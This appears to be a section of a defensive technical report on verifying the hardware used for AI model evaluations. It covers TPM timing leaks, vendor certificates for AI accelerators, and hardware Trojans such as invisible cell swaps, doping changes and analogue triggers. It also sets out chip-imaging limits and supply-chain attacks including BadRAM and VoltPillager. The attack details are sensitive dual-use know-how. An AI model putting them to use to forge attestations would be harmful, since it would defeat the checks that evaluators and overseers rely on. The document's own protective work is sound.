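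TPM-FAIL is a strong reason not to rely on a certificate in an evaluation. A dishonest operator can ask a device for thousands of signatures, time them undisturbed, and could recover the type of key that signs results. But certification isn't worthless, because this is one case and nobody knows how many leaks laboratories caught in other products before those products went on sale.

Encryption Consulting's *FIPS 140-3* lists eleven areas in the newer standard, including a new one that covers side channels such as timing. NIST introduced this area without approved tests for it, and the public documents for many validated modules mark it as not applicable. A buyer should therefore ask whether the laboratory measured timing, and on which operations.

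### Open designs

Independent researchers found the TPM leak through external measurements. If the design had been public, they could have read the code that caused it. Baker and colleagues therefore want well-vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing that vendors would build into leading AI chips. Publishing a sound design shouldn't help an attacker much, because only the keys need to be secret.

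The root of trust is the most useful part of a design to publish. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that a root in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware but can't easily be patched, so it should be as small and simple as possible. Careful review before manufacture is worthwhile because the component is small and its flaws are hard to fix later.

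**OpenTitan** is a complete security chip. Google and the non-profit engineering company lowRISC lead the project and publish its RTL, start-up code, documentation and tests. In 2025 Google announced that the chip maker Nuvoton had begun producing the first commercial version, initially for Chromebooks. An evaluator could use such a chip to check a server's firmware at start-up. It would not make a GPU on the same server more trustworthy, because the GPU signs with its own key.

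**Caliptra** is a block of circuitry that a vendor places inside a larger processor, where it measures the firmware and signs attestations. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, and the RTL and firmware are public. Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) to assess it under the S.A.F.E. requirements in August and September 2023. NCC Group reported findings in the read-only start-up code and other parts before Caliptra's first full release in 2024, while mistakes were still easy to fix. The assessment does not cover anything the project added later.

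Most major AI hardware companies back Caliptra, but that doesn't show that a given product contains it. NVIDIA's H100 went on sale in 2022, too early to include the released design. AMD said in 2024 that it planned to put Caliptra into products from 2026. A buyer should treat such a plan as unfulfilled until the vendor names a part number.

Naming the part does not prove that the vendor built the chip from the published files. Software turns RTL into a layout of transistors, using cell libraries that the factory keeps confidential, and the factory then prints that layout. Someone could change the circuit at either step. OpenTitan also relies on parts that its manufacturing partner supplies and does not publish, such as the flash memory and some analogue circuits. Caliptra carries a further risk because the vendor connects the block to the rest of the processor, and a poorly protected test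 port could expose what the block protects.

A chip's own attestation can't prove that it was built to its design, because an altered chip could send the expected answer. Baker and colleagues list deciding whether a scan of a finished chip matches the code for its design as an open research problem. Imaging can do part of this, at a cost. An open design at least gives an inspector something to compare the image with.

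### How AI accelerators measure up

Baker and colleagues complained in 2025 that NVIDIA's GPUs have no region reserved for security functions and that chip companies rarely hire leading laboratories to attack their products. The evidence available in late 2026 only partly addresses these complaints.

NVIDIA's H100, the GPU that both the OpenMined pilot and the AVERI test used, now has an outside certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that it achieved FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2, under certificate 5446. Corsec is the consultancy that guided NVIDIA through validation, but a buyer can check the claim by looking up the certificate number. The certificate shows that a laboratory checked the GPU against a list of requirements. This isn't the red-teaming that Baker and colleagues asked for, because an attacker looks for weaknesses that such a list omits.

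The claim about a reserved region is too strong if it means that the GPUs have no dedicated security hardware. NVIDIA's published driver code refers to a separate small processor that manages secure start-up on the H100 and its successors. NVIDIA has published little that would let an outsider judge whether that processor's isolation would withstand a determined attacker.

NVIDIA's newer server CPU, Vera, may have a more clearly separated security unit. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks certification records, shows a module called "NVIDIA Vera PSC" in government review from 16 September 2026 until at least 6 November. In NVIDIA's other chips, PSC stands for platform security controller. The module was no longer on NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 30 November. It may have passed, NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of nine entries that the list hides.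 A certificate for Vera wouldn't cover the GPU beside it.

The only AMD product on NIST's *IUT List* of 28 November 2026, which shows modules still with testing laboratories, is the Versal, a reprogrammable chip outside AMD's Instinct line of AI accelerators. Vendors choose whether to be listed, so Instinct's absence proves little. AMD does better on outside review. Microsoft names it among the first companies to try out a published short-form audit under S.A.F.E., for its MI300X accelerator. That audit is a counterexample to the complaint, although how much it counts depends on which scopes the laboratory covered.

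Google has five hardware modules on the same list, but none of their entries mentions a TPU, Google's own AI accelerator. Four of the five share names with Intel modules on NIST's lists, so they probably belong to the infrastructure chip that the two companies developed together. In 2025, Google hired NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, its service for running models privately on TPUs. The reviewers found the design robust against outsiders and individual insiders, but not against Google if the whole company decided to look, which is the main threat when evaluating Google's own model.

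The three vendors have made more progress on certificates and firmware reviews than on testing against physical attacks. None appears to have published a full attempt by an outside laboratory to physically break the root of trust in a current AI accelerator.

### What to ask a vendor

A test can run slowly, so an evaluator can choose a well-reviewed older chip over the fastest new one if the model fits on it. The evaluator should ask the vendor for each answer in writing, tied to a part number and a firmware version. If the developer will host the test, the third and fourth questions matter most, because if the vendor can't answer them, the evaluator has to trust the developer.

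| Question | What a satisfactory answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which component holds the attestation key, and does a certificate cover it? | The component's name, a certificate number, and a public boundary diagram with the component inside it |
| Which versions did the laboratory test, and which will you ship? | Identical version numbers, or a list of every difference and a date for revalidation |
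| What do your certificates assume about the operator? | A security target that treats the operator as hostile and able to open the case, or a plain admission that it does not |
| Who has attacked the root of trust physically? | A named outside laboratory, the time and design access it had, and results for timing, power and induced faults |
| May we read the full report? | The confidential report under a non-disclosure agreement, including unresolved findings |
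| Which sites designed, made, packaged and loaded keys into the chip? | The company and country for each site, recent audit reports, and a platform certificate (a signed list of parts) for the finished server |
| Does the chip contain an open root of trust? | The exact release, every change the vendor made, the parts it keeps secret, and any independent comparison with a finished chip |
| What will you do when someone finds a flaw? | A deadline for telling customers, an end date for support, the flaws that firmware cannot repair, and terms for replacing the chip |

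## Checking that a chip matches its design

A vendor's written answers about a chip's design and who reviewed it can't show that the chip in the server matches that design, because most vendors pay another company to manufacture it. The most direct check is to take a chip apart, photograph its circuits and compare the photographs with the drawing sent to the factory. Researchers have done this with good results on older kinds of chip, but nobody appears to have published a comparable check of a current AI chip.

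### Between the finished layout and the wafer

Engineers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one job, such as inverting a signal or storing a bit. A cell library typically has a few hundred types. Software picks the cells a design needs, places them in rows and wires them together. The result is the layout, a file that describes every shape on every layer of the chip. The factory, called a foundry, turns the layout into masks, the stencils it uses to print those layers onto a silicon wafer.

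An attacker can change a chip's layout after the designers have finished checking it. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could intercept the file on its way to the foundry, break into the foundry's file storage, or work at the foundry with access to the intermediate files. The other foundry staff don't need to know about the change, because they make the altered chips by their normal procedure.

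*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) assumes that this attacker can't enlarge the chip or move its existing parts, so any new circuit has to fit into the gaps. According to *TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), most Trojans need some combination of empty places in the rows of cells, free tracks for wires, and enough slack in the circuit's timing that an extra gate doesn't make a signal arrive late. Designers often plug the empty places with filler cells that do no computing, but an attacker can delete most of these without harming the chip. The attacker must also work out which wires to tap. A public specification makes that easier, which is a drawback of open chip designs.

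After manufacture, testers feed inputs to each chip and compare its outputs with the expected ones. These tests are for finding manufacturing defects, and engineers derive them from the original design, which contains no Trojan. A typical Trojan has a trigger, which responds to a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. The chip works correctly until that condition occurs. If the condition is the arrival of one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

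### What a Trojan changes

The change an attacker makes determines which checks can find it.

| Kind of Trojan | Physical change | What a photograph could show | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added logic | New cells and wires in the gaps | Cells where the layout has none | A digital trigger that counts events can need hundreds of gates |
| Swapped cells | One library cell in place of another of the same width | A different pattern of contacts, unless the two cells look alike | A few swaps can alter existing logic but can't easily add a trigger |
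| Altered doping | Different impurities in a few transistors | Nothing in the wiring, and only a faint contrast in special images | The existing circuit restricts what the Trojan can do |
| Analogue trigger | As little as one small cell that stores charge | One extra cell | Temperature and manufacturing variation affect when it fires |

Doping means adding small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing the doping of a few transistors could fix their outputs permanently at 0 or 1. Of their examples, the attack on a random-number generator matters most for evaluations. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains this attack in detail.

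The generator encrypts a 128-bit seed under a 128-bit key and outputs the result. The Trojan fixes all but 32 of those 256 bits at values the attacker knows. The output still passes statistical tests, because encryption makes even a nearly constant input look random. But the attacker has to try only 2³² possibilities, about 4.3 billion, instead of 2¹²⁸. In the Attestable Audits protocol, the TEE generates its private key *sk* from random numbers. If those numbers came from this generator, the attacker could try every possible key on ordinary computers and decrypt both the weights and the tests.

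The generator also tests itself each time it starts, but the Trojan passes this test. The self-test feeds a fixed series of patterns through the circuit, compresses the responses into a 32-bit number and compares it with the correct one. Because different circuits can produce the same number, an attacker who knows the patterns can simulate different fixed values until one set passes, which Dubrova and colleagues estimate would take about two billion attempts. They propose making the patterns depend on a key that a trusted party loads after manufacture, so the attacker can't know in advance which test the Trojan must pass.

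Yang and colleagues demonstrated an analogue trigger, which relies on electric charge instead of digital logic. A capacitor gains a little charge whenever a chosen wire switches, and the charge leaks away when the wire stops switching. Normal programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but a program written for the attack can switch it fast enough. The full capacitor then flips the bit that records whether a program has supervisor privileges. The team added this circuit to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked, and a varied set of ordinary test programs never triggered it. Software that checks digital designs couldn't have found the trigger, because it models only ones and zeros.

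Yang and colleagues see a trade-off between hiding a Trojan from tests and hiding it from photographs. A doping Trojan adds no parts but can't easily include a sophisticated trigger, so it is more likely to show up in tests. A complex digital trigger is hard to set off by accident but takes up space that an inspector can see. The analogue trigger hides fairly well from both. Wang and colleagues note that it may need only 20 empty places, which even a very tightly packed layout will have.

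### Photographing a chip cell by cell

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. It can resolve far smaller details than an optical microscope can, but it images only material near the surface, so an inspector has to remove whatever covers the part being checked.

A finished chip's transistors sit near one face of a much thicker slab of silicon, under many layers of wiring. Two ways of imaging a chip both destroy it. Delayering strips the wiring layer by layer and photographs each one. The other method starts from the back, where there is only silicon to remove. *EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) describes this second method. A mill quickly grinds away most of the slab, slow polishing removes the scratches the mill leaves, and a plasma removes what is left. A microscope can then scan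 the chip quickly at low resolution and rescan the important areas at higher resolution.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested inspection from the back of the chip on four real chips for the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The chips were made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology, where a smaller number means finer features). The team had the design files because Moos had designed the chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that nobody could insert a Trojan into a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files instead. The inspectors then had to find where the chips differed from the files, without knowing what to look for or where.

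The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, which is few enough for a person to review. At the same rate of about one in 3,000, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. Dirt caused some of the trouble at 28 nm, because a single speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The team expected that a clean room and a microscope built for imaging chips would help.

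The inspection found 37 of the 40 changes overall, but it did much worse at the smallest size, 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues report that 24 of the changes were swapped cells, six on each chip. All three misses were among the six swaps at 28 nm, so the inspection found only half of them. Six attempts can't establish a reliable rate (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%), but half is a better guess than 37 in 40 for the chance of detecting a swapped cell on a chip of that generation.

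### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues used the 2023 images to find out whether the misses came from blurry images or from cells that look the same. Better microscopes would solve the problem only if blurry images were the cause.

They reduced each cell to its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots when seen from the back. Single images contain false dots and miss real ones, so the team aligned 50 examples of each type of cell and kept the dots that appeared in most of them. This gave a clean pattern for each type. They then compared every pair of types that had the same width and did different jobs. If *A* and *B* are the sets of vias in two aligned cells, their similarity is

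*S* = (vias that match) / (all distinct vias) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If 12 of 16 distinct vias match, *S* is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the two patterns are identical.

Averaging removes most of the noise, but the cells in the 28 nm library still resembled one another more than those in the older libraries did, and five of its pairs were identical. Most of the near-identical pairs across the four libraries were logical inversions, in which one cell always outputs the opposite of the other. An inverter can look just like a buffer, which passes its input through unchanged. XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, can look like XNOR, which outputs 1 when they agree. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions".

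They also built a new detector. The 2023 method flagged a cell if it fitted its expected pattern badly. The new one flags a cell only if another cell type fits clearly better, which makes it less sensitive to stray dots. The table compares the two methods on the 24 original swaps.

| Node | Mean similarity | Identical pairs | Swaps missed, 2023 method | Swaps missed, new method | False alarms, 2023 method | False alarms, new method |
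|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new detector missed nothing. The paper says it also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but its own figures show a reduction on only two, the 90 nm and 28 nm chips. On the 65 nm chip, bright blemishes in the images looked like vias. Dorschel and colleagues suggest combining the two methods because they tend to fail for different reasons.

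Despite the zero misses, the detector can fail to find swaps between cells that look alike. The people who made the 2023 changes weren't trying to pick such cells. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between the most similar pairs, the detector nearly always missed those between identical patterns. Even at 65 nm, where no two patterns are identical, the detector missed about half the swaps for two of the ten most similar pairs.

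To show what such swaps could do, the team drew complete layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. They swapped three cells in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version, after which the circuit that checks programs' permissions approved every request. Any program could then read protected keys or bypass the firmware checks at start-up. The swaps needed no new wiring because the old and new cells' connections lined up exactly.

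Nobody manufactured these altered processors, so the team inferred from the 2023 images of the same kinds of cell that the swaps would be invisible. The inference is better supported at 28 nm, where some patterns are identical, than at 65 nm, where none are. This backdoor also has no trigger, so a simple test that attempts a forbidden action and expects a refusal should expose it. A version that stayed dormant would need many more swaps, and each would give an inspector another chance to notice the tampering. The experiment shows that photographs alone aren't enough, but not that a Trojan can evade both photographs and good tests.

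### Designing chips that are easier to check

Dorschel and colleagues propose keeping look-alike cells out of the design. At 28 nm, the designer would tell the layout software not to use nine types of cell. The attacker could still take those cells from the foundry's library, but they would no longer resemble anything in the layout, so a swap would be detectable. Excluding the cells increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and worsened timing by 0.047%. Each library needs analysing only once, which for the 28 nm library took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of a person's time.

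This seems well worth doing for a new security chip, but it doesn't help someone who buys a finished GPU, because only the designer can bar the cells. It also has limits, which Dorschel and colleagues state:

- They considered only swaps between cells in the same library, so altered doping, modified masks and other changes by a fully malicious foundry fall outside the result.
- They assumed that the finished design was honest and contained no backdoor.
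- Two cells that look identical in these images might differ under a sharper microscope or one that reveals doping.
- They didn't check whether electrical measurements or functional tests would find the swaps.
- They studied four libraries, only one of them at 28 nm. They expect smaller nodes to be worse, but this is a prediction. Another team found no identical via patterns in a 55 nm library.

Whether inspection can find altered doping depends on how much the inspector will spend. Special electron-microscope techniques can make it visible, but they require good images of the contact layer. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that these images cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer, and they consider the search extremely difficult in practice for a large modern chip.

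Other designers try to prevent the attack. Wang and colleagues combine a tightly packed layout with logic locking, which adds gates that work properly only after a trusted party loads a secret key. The foundry never has the key, so an attacker there can't fully work out what the circuit does or where a Trojan would be useful. But the attacker can first try to work out the key or remove the lock, and machine-learning attacks have broken earlier locks in this way. Wang and colleagues report that their scheme resisted several of those attacks, and attempts to insert Trojans, on the layouts from two public contests.

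Al Hasan and colleagues propose using the empty space for a reference circuit that contains one of every type of cell. The circuit is simple enough for testers to check exhaustively. Once it passes, photographs of its cells show what genuine ones look like on that chip, so the inspector doesn't need a separate chip known to be clean.

The foundry that makes a chip also makes any circuit on it that guards against Trojans, and could alter that circuit too. Dorschel and colleagues therefore put ordinary procedures first: authenticating the layout file when sending it, restricting who can open it and logging every change. They would then screen the cell library and run functional and electrical tests, using microscopy only for designs that justify the expense. An evaluator can ask a vendor for evidence of every step except microscopy without destroying any chips.

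### How many chips to destroy

The photographed chip can't run the evaluation, so inspecting it provides only indirect evidence about the chips that do. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chips an attacker altered.

Suppose a fraction *f* of a large delivery contains the Trojan, and an inspection notices it with probability *s*. One randomly chosen chip reveals the attack with probability *sf*. If the inspections are independent, the chance that *n* chips reveal it is

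*P* = 1 − (1 − *sf*)ⁿ.

To reach a chosen *P*, the inspector needs *n* ≥ ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *sf*). The table gives *n* for a 95% chance of detection. The last column is based on a price of $30,000 per chip and excludes laboratory costs.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to destroy if *s* = 1 | Chips to destroy if *s* = 0.5 | Cost of chips if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | $30,000 |
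| 10% | 29 | 59 | $870,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | $9 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | $90 million |

If *s* = 0, as for a swap between identical-looking cells, *P* is zero however many chips the inspector destroys.

The middle column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of success. That is reasonable if dust causes the misses. But if swaps are missed because half of all possible swaps look exactly like the original, a swap missed on one chip will be missed on every chip. The chance of detection is then 0.5 × (1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ), which never exceeds 50%, however many chips are inspected. An inspector who wants better odds needs a different kind of image or a different test.

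Sampling is more likely to detect tampering across a whole production run than tampering with a few chips. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, point out that a foundry could use a second set of masks for part of a batch if the gain justified the expense. If one chip in a batch of 1,000 is altered and an inspector destroys 50 at random, the altered chip has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The inspector would have to destroy 950 chips to have a 95% chance of catching it.

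A cheaper defence against rare altered chips is for the evaluator to choose at random, after delivery, which chips will run the test. If one chip in 1,000 is altered, an evaluation on eight chips has a 0.8% chance of including an altered one. Destructively inspecting a few other chips from the same delivery covers the case in which most of them are altered. This works only if the evaluator chooses both sets of chips and keeps control of them afterwards, because a developer could otherwise exchange the chosen server for another.

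### Inspection that leaves the chip working

An evaluator could use a non-destructive method to check the same chip that runs the test. Several such methods exist, but each either misses fine detail or is hard to use in practice.

| Method | What it observes | Finest detail | Cost and speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray tomography | Wires and transistors in three dimensions | A few nanometres in the best experiments | Needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, for fine detail | Covers only tiny volumes at that detail |
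| Infrared imaging through the back | Outlines of larger structures | Around a micrometre | Relatively cheap and fast | Can't separate the cells of a modern chip |
| Diamond magnetic microscope | Magnetic fields from currents in the chip | 5–10 micrometres | Specialised laboratory instrument, 1–5 minutes per image | Sees only circuits that change the current |
| Electromagnetic probe | The same fields, one point at a time | About 60 micrometres | Standard laboratory equipment, but slow to cover a chip | Blurs small circuits together |
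| Power measurement | Total current into the chip | None | Cheapest, and practical for every chip | A small Trojan disappears in normal variation |

X-rays come closest to replacing the electron microscope. In 2024, physicists at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported in *Nature* that they had imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. That is sharp enough to show individual transistors, but they imaged only a tiny sample, not a whole processor.

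The magnetic microscope uses a thin diamond with deliberate flaws that glow under green light. The glow depends on the local magnetic field, so a camera can map the currents beneath the diamond across an area 3.7 mm square. Ashok and colleagues used it on a reprogrammable chip that they could configure with or without a Trojan. Software sorted the unlabelled images into groups, so the method doesn't need a chip known to be clean. The method detected Trojans whose trigger took up as little as 0.5% of the logic in the circuit under test.

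That is useful against a substantial added circuit, but not against the stealthiest attacks. Ashok and colleagues exclude altered doping, analogue triggers and changes that add no logic. They opened the chip's package to bring the diamond closer, and left tests on chips with fixed circuits for later work.

According to Dubrova and colleagues, power and similar measurements can detect Trojans no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even at the better figure, the smallest detectable Trojan would have eight million transistors, whereas the analogue trigger needs only a few. These methods often also need a clean chip for comparison, which a buyer who distrusts the foundry doesn't have. Finer manufacturing makes the comparison harder, according to Wang and colleagues, because natural differences between Trojan-free chips increasingly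 mask the effect of a Trojan.

### Current AI chips

The H100 is made on a 5 nm-class process, and some newer AI chips are made on a 3 nm-class process. The public images that Puschner's and Dorschel's teams used go down only to 28 nm, which is several generations older. No published experiment seems to give a detection rate for Trojans in a current AI chip, so *s* in the sampling formula is unknown for the chips that evaluators use.

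Large chips also take a long time to scan. Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 22 nm chip measuring 4 mm by 4 mm in under a day, which they said would be ten times faster than existing methods. The H100's silicon covers 814 square millimetres, about 51 times that area, so scanning one at the target speed would take about 51 days, and longer in practice because its features are finer. Some of the newest processes also move the power wiring to the back of the chip, where an inspector would have to strip it off before photographing the transistors from that side.

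Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could get much of the needed speed by spending more money. A modern chip has up to 100 layers. Inspectors could strip each of 100 copies down to a different layer and image them all at once, using several microscopes or many electron beams. Because the images would be noisy, each layer would need several copies, so one complete picture would use up hundreds of chips.

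A cheaper option is to photograph only the part of the chip that stores the keys and signs attestations. Baker and colleagues warn that this part could be a decoy, so the inspector must still confirm that it is connected to the rest of the chip. A Trojan elsewhere on the chip could also leak a model's weights without touching the signing circuit.

Even perfect photographs can't show that a chip matches its design without a trustworthy layout to compare them with. Vendors treat their layouts as trade secrets, so an evaluator would need the vendor's cooperation or a neutral laboratory. If the vendor is under suspicion, the laboratory must also check that the layout implements the published design and that the design has no backdoor. The laboratory could check the layout by rerunning the vendor's design software, but a single job can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software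 may not produce the same layout twice. Parties who can't accept these gaps would have to supervise the manufacture together, or run their most important checks on a smaller and older kind of chip that an inspector can photograph in full.

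## Checking the server from factory to data centre

A trustworthy chip can still end up in a compromised server, because packaging contractors, board assemblers and carriers all handle it after it leaves the foundry. A board is easier to inspect than a chip, because most of its parts are large enough to see and the machine still works afterwards.

### Counterfeits, implants and interception in transit

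Most counterfeit equipment is made for profit. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco network switches, which their owner had noticed when a software update stopped them working. The counterfeiters had bypassed Cisco's authenticity checks, but F-Secure found no backdoor. Such a switch would still be unacceptable in an evaluation, because its maker has disabled the checks that later measurements depend on.

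The management controller is a more useful target for a spy. This small computer on the server's board runs even when the server is switched off, and lets staff remotely restart the machine, view its screen and install firmware. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described malware that had infected the management controllers of HPE servers. It blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. An attacker can install such malware before delivery or later, through flaws in how the controller accepts updates.

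Interception in transit is well documented. A 2010 internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden leaked and Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes how staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret site, installed implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. Photographs show people opening a Cisco carton. A separate NSA catalogue, which *Der Spiegel* published in 2013, includes a hardware implant for two models of Dell server but does not show how often anyone used it. Cisco's security chief said in 2015 that the company had begun shipping some sensitive orders to addresses with no connection to the customer.

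The best-known claim about hardware implants in servers remains in dispute. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips to be added to boards that subcontractors made for Supermicro, a US server company. The report, which cited 17 unnamed sources, said that the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips gave attackers access through the management controller.

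Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in detail, and Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards, including the type described in the article, and reported in December 2018 that the firm had found no malicious hardware. In February 2021 Bloomberg published a second report, which described three incidents involving added chips or altered firmware, and a long FBI investigation. Supermicro called this a mishmash of inaccurate allegations and said the US government had never contacted it about such an investigation. Bloomberg stands by both reports.

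Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards described in Bloomberg's 2018 story in the eight years since. Secrecy might explain this if intelligence agencies hold the evidence, but the story said many companies were affected, so the lack of a board counts against it. Adding a malicious chip is feasible, though. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins added a $2 chip to a Cisco firewall, using tools that cost under $200, and gained administrator access. Evaluators should therefore plan for added parts whether or not Bloomberg was right.

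### The platform certificate

A buyer who wants to spot a swapped part needs to know which parts the manufacturer installed. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that wrote the TPM standard, defines a format for this list in its *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020). The manufacturer records the make, model and serial number of the server and its components, then signs the list. This signed list, called a platform certificate, also refers to the certificate of the server's TPM. The buyer can challenge the TPM to prove that it holds the matching private key, which confirms that the list belongs to this machine and not to another of the same model.

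A TPM can't prove by itself that it is in the device where the buyer expects it, so someone could move a genuine chip from an approved server to a different one. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) leaves this check to the platform certificate.

The software accepts the server if the parts it reports match the signed list. The buyer wants to know whether the parts physically inside match the list, and the software's check doesn't establish this. An added chip that reports nothing is missing from the server's report, and a counterfeit that copies the original part's serial number appears there as the original. The software also gets much of the report from the server's own firmware or management controller, so an attacker who controls either can supply the expected list.

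The check is therefore good at finding mistakes, ordinary counterfeits and careless swaps. It is much weaker against an intelligence service, but still worth having. SoS-VO's *NSA Releases Guidance on Acceptance Testing for Supply Chain Risk Management* reports that the NSA tells US agencies running national security systems to buy computers with a TPM and a platform certificate, and to test both before accepting the machines.

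### NIST's acceptance procedure

In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST SP 1800-34), Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) used commercial and open-source tools to build a working version of this check, which follows a machine from manufacture into use.

1. The manufacturer, or a company that assembles systems from its parts, creates the signed list and ties it to the device's identity.
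2. When the machine arrives, the buyer's administrator retrieves the list and checks who signed it and whether anyone has altered it.
3. The administrator confirms that the list belongs to this device, by checking the TPM against the one that the list names.
4. A tool collects the details of the parts now in the machine and compares them with the list.
5. If everything matches, the administrator enters the machine in the organisation's inventory. If not, the machine stays out of service while someone finds out why.
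6. The organisation repeats the comparison while the machine is in use, and sends the results to the system that its security staff monitor.

Five suppliers provided equipment:

| Supplier | Equipment | Supplier's checking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | PowerEdge R650 server, Precision 3530 laptop | Secured Component Verification |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | ProLiant DL360 Gen 10 server | Platform Certificate Verification Tool |
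| HP Inc. | Two EliteBook 840 G7 laptops | Sure Start and other firmware tools |
| Intel | HP EliteBook and Lenovo ThinkPad laptops | Transparent Supply Chain tools |
| Seagate Government Solutions | Three 18-terabyte hard drives and a drive enclosure | Interfaces for firmware attestation and device authentication |

The NSA contributed HIRS, an open-source tool for validating platform certificates, and the security company Eclypsium contributed a firmware scanner. The project was meant to demonstrate a process, so it does not report how often the process would catch a determined attacker. Its equipment included no GPUs or other AI accelerators. The procedure should also work for an AI server, but the buyer has to ask whether the manufacturer's list covers the GPUs, the board they sit on and the chips that connect them.

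### Accepting an eight-GPU server

Suppose an evaluator receives a server with eight GPUs and two processors. The counts below are close to those of NVIDIA's DGX H100, though details vary between models. Before switching the server on, the evaluator compares the serial numbers on the case and the seals with numbers that the manufacturer sent separately. The evaluator then starts the server without a network connection, from a drive they prepared. They check the firmware measurements before running the parts comparison, because altered firmware could falsify the comparison.

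Some of the server's parts can prove their identity by signing a fresh challenge with a private key. Others report only a serial number, which a counterfeiter can copy, and the rest report nothing that an inventory tool would normally read.

| Part | Identity it can give | What a substitute could do to an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, 2 processors | Signature from the chip's own key | A genuine chip whose key the attacker has already copied would allow forged results |
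| TPM | Signature from its own key | A TPM taken from an approved server could make another server pass as that one |
| Management controller | Signature on some models | Change firmware, restart the machine, or return a false parts list |
| 4 chips linking the GPUs | Signature on some models | Copy weights and prompts, if the links are unencrypted |
| 10 network cards | Serial number and network address, signature on some models | Record the timing and volume of traffic, or try to read the server's memory |
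| 10 drives | Serial number, signature on some models | Return old or altered files, which a hash check should catch |
| 32 memory modules | Serial number in a small chip that can often be rewritten | Misreport their size and so defeat the TEE's isolation |
| 6 power supplies | Serial number | Record power use, or interrupt the test |
| Voltage regulators | Usually nothing | Disturb a processor until it makes an exploitable error |
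| Cables and connectors | Nothing | Conceal a device that records or redirects signals |

BadRAM, a laboratory attack that De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in 2024, shows why minor components matter. Altering the small identification chip on a memory module made the module report more memory than it had. Two addresses then led to the same piece of memory, and the operator could use one to interfere with what a TEE had stored at the other. The attack defeated the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP with equipment costing about $10. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory configuration during start-up. Comparing serial numbers would not have detected the altered module, because its serial number was correct.

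The second attack, VoltPillager, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, used a circuit costing about $30, attached to the line through which an Intel processor controls its voltage regulator. The circuit briefly lowered the voltage, causing calculation errors inside an SGX enclave that revealed an encryption key. The extra circuit would not appear on a parts list, but someone who opened the case and compared the board with a good photograph might notice it. A parts list would also miss interposers that an operator fits to the memory slots of a running server.

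False alarms are a more ordinary problem. The table contains 74 parts that report some identity. If the tool misreads one part in a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mismatch is 1 − 0.999⁷⁴, or about 7%. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and that large AI systems have almost no spare capacity to cover the loss. Staff will therefore be tempted to clear mismatches without investigating them. The evaluator should write down beforehand who may clear a mismatch and what evidence they need. While a mismatch is being investigated, the evaluator should use another server if one is available.

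### Apple's checks on its own AI servers

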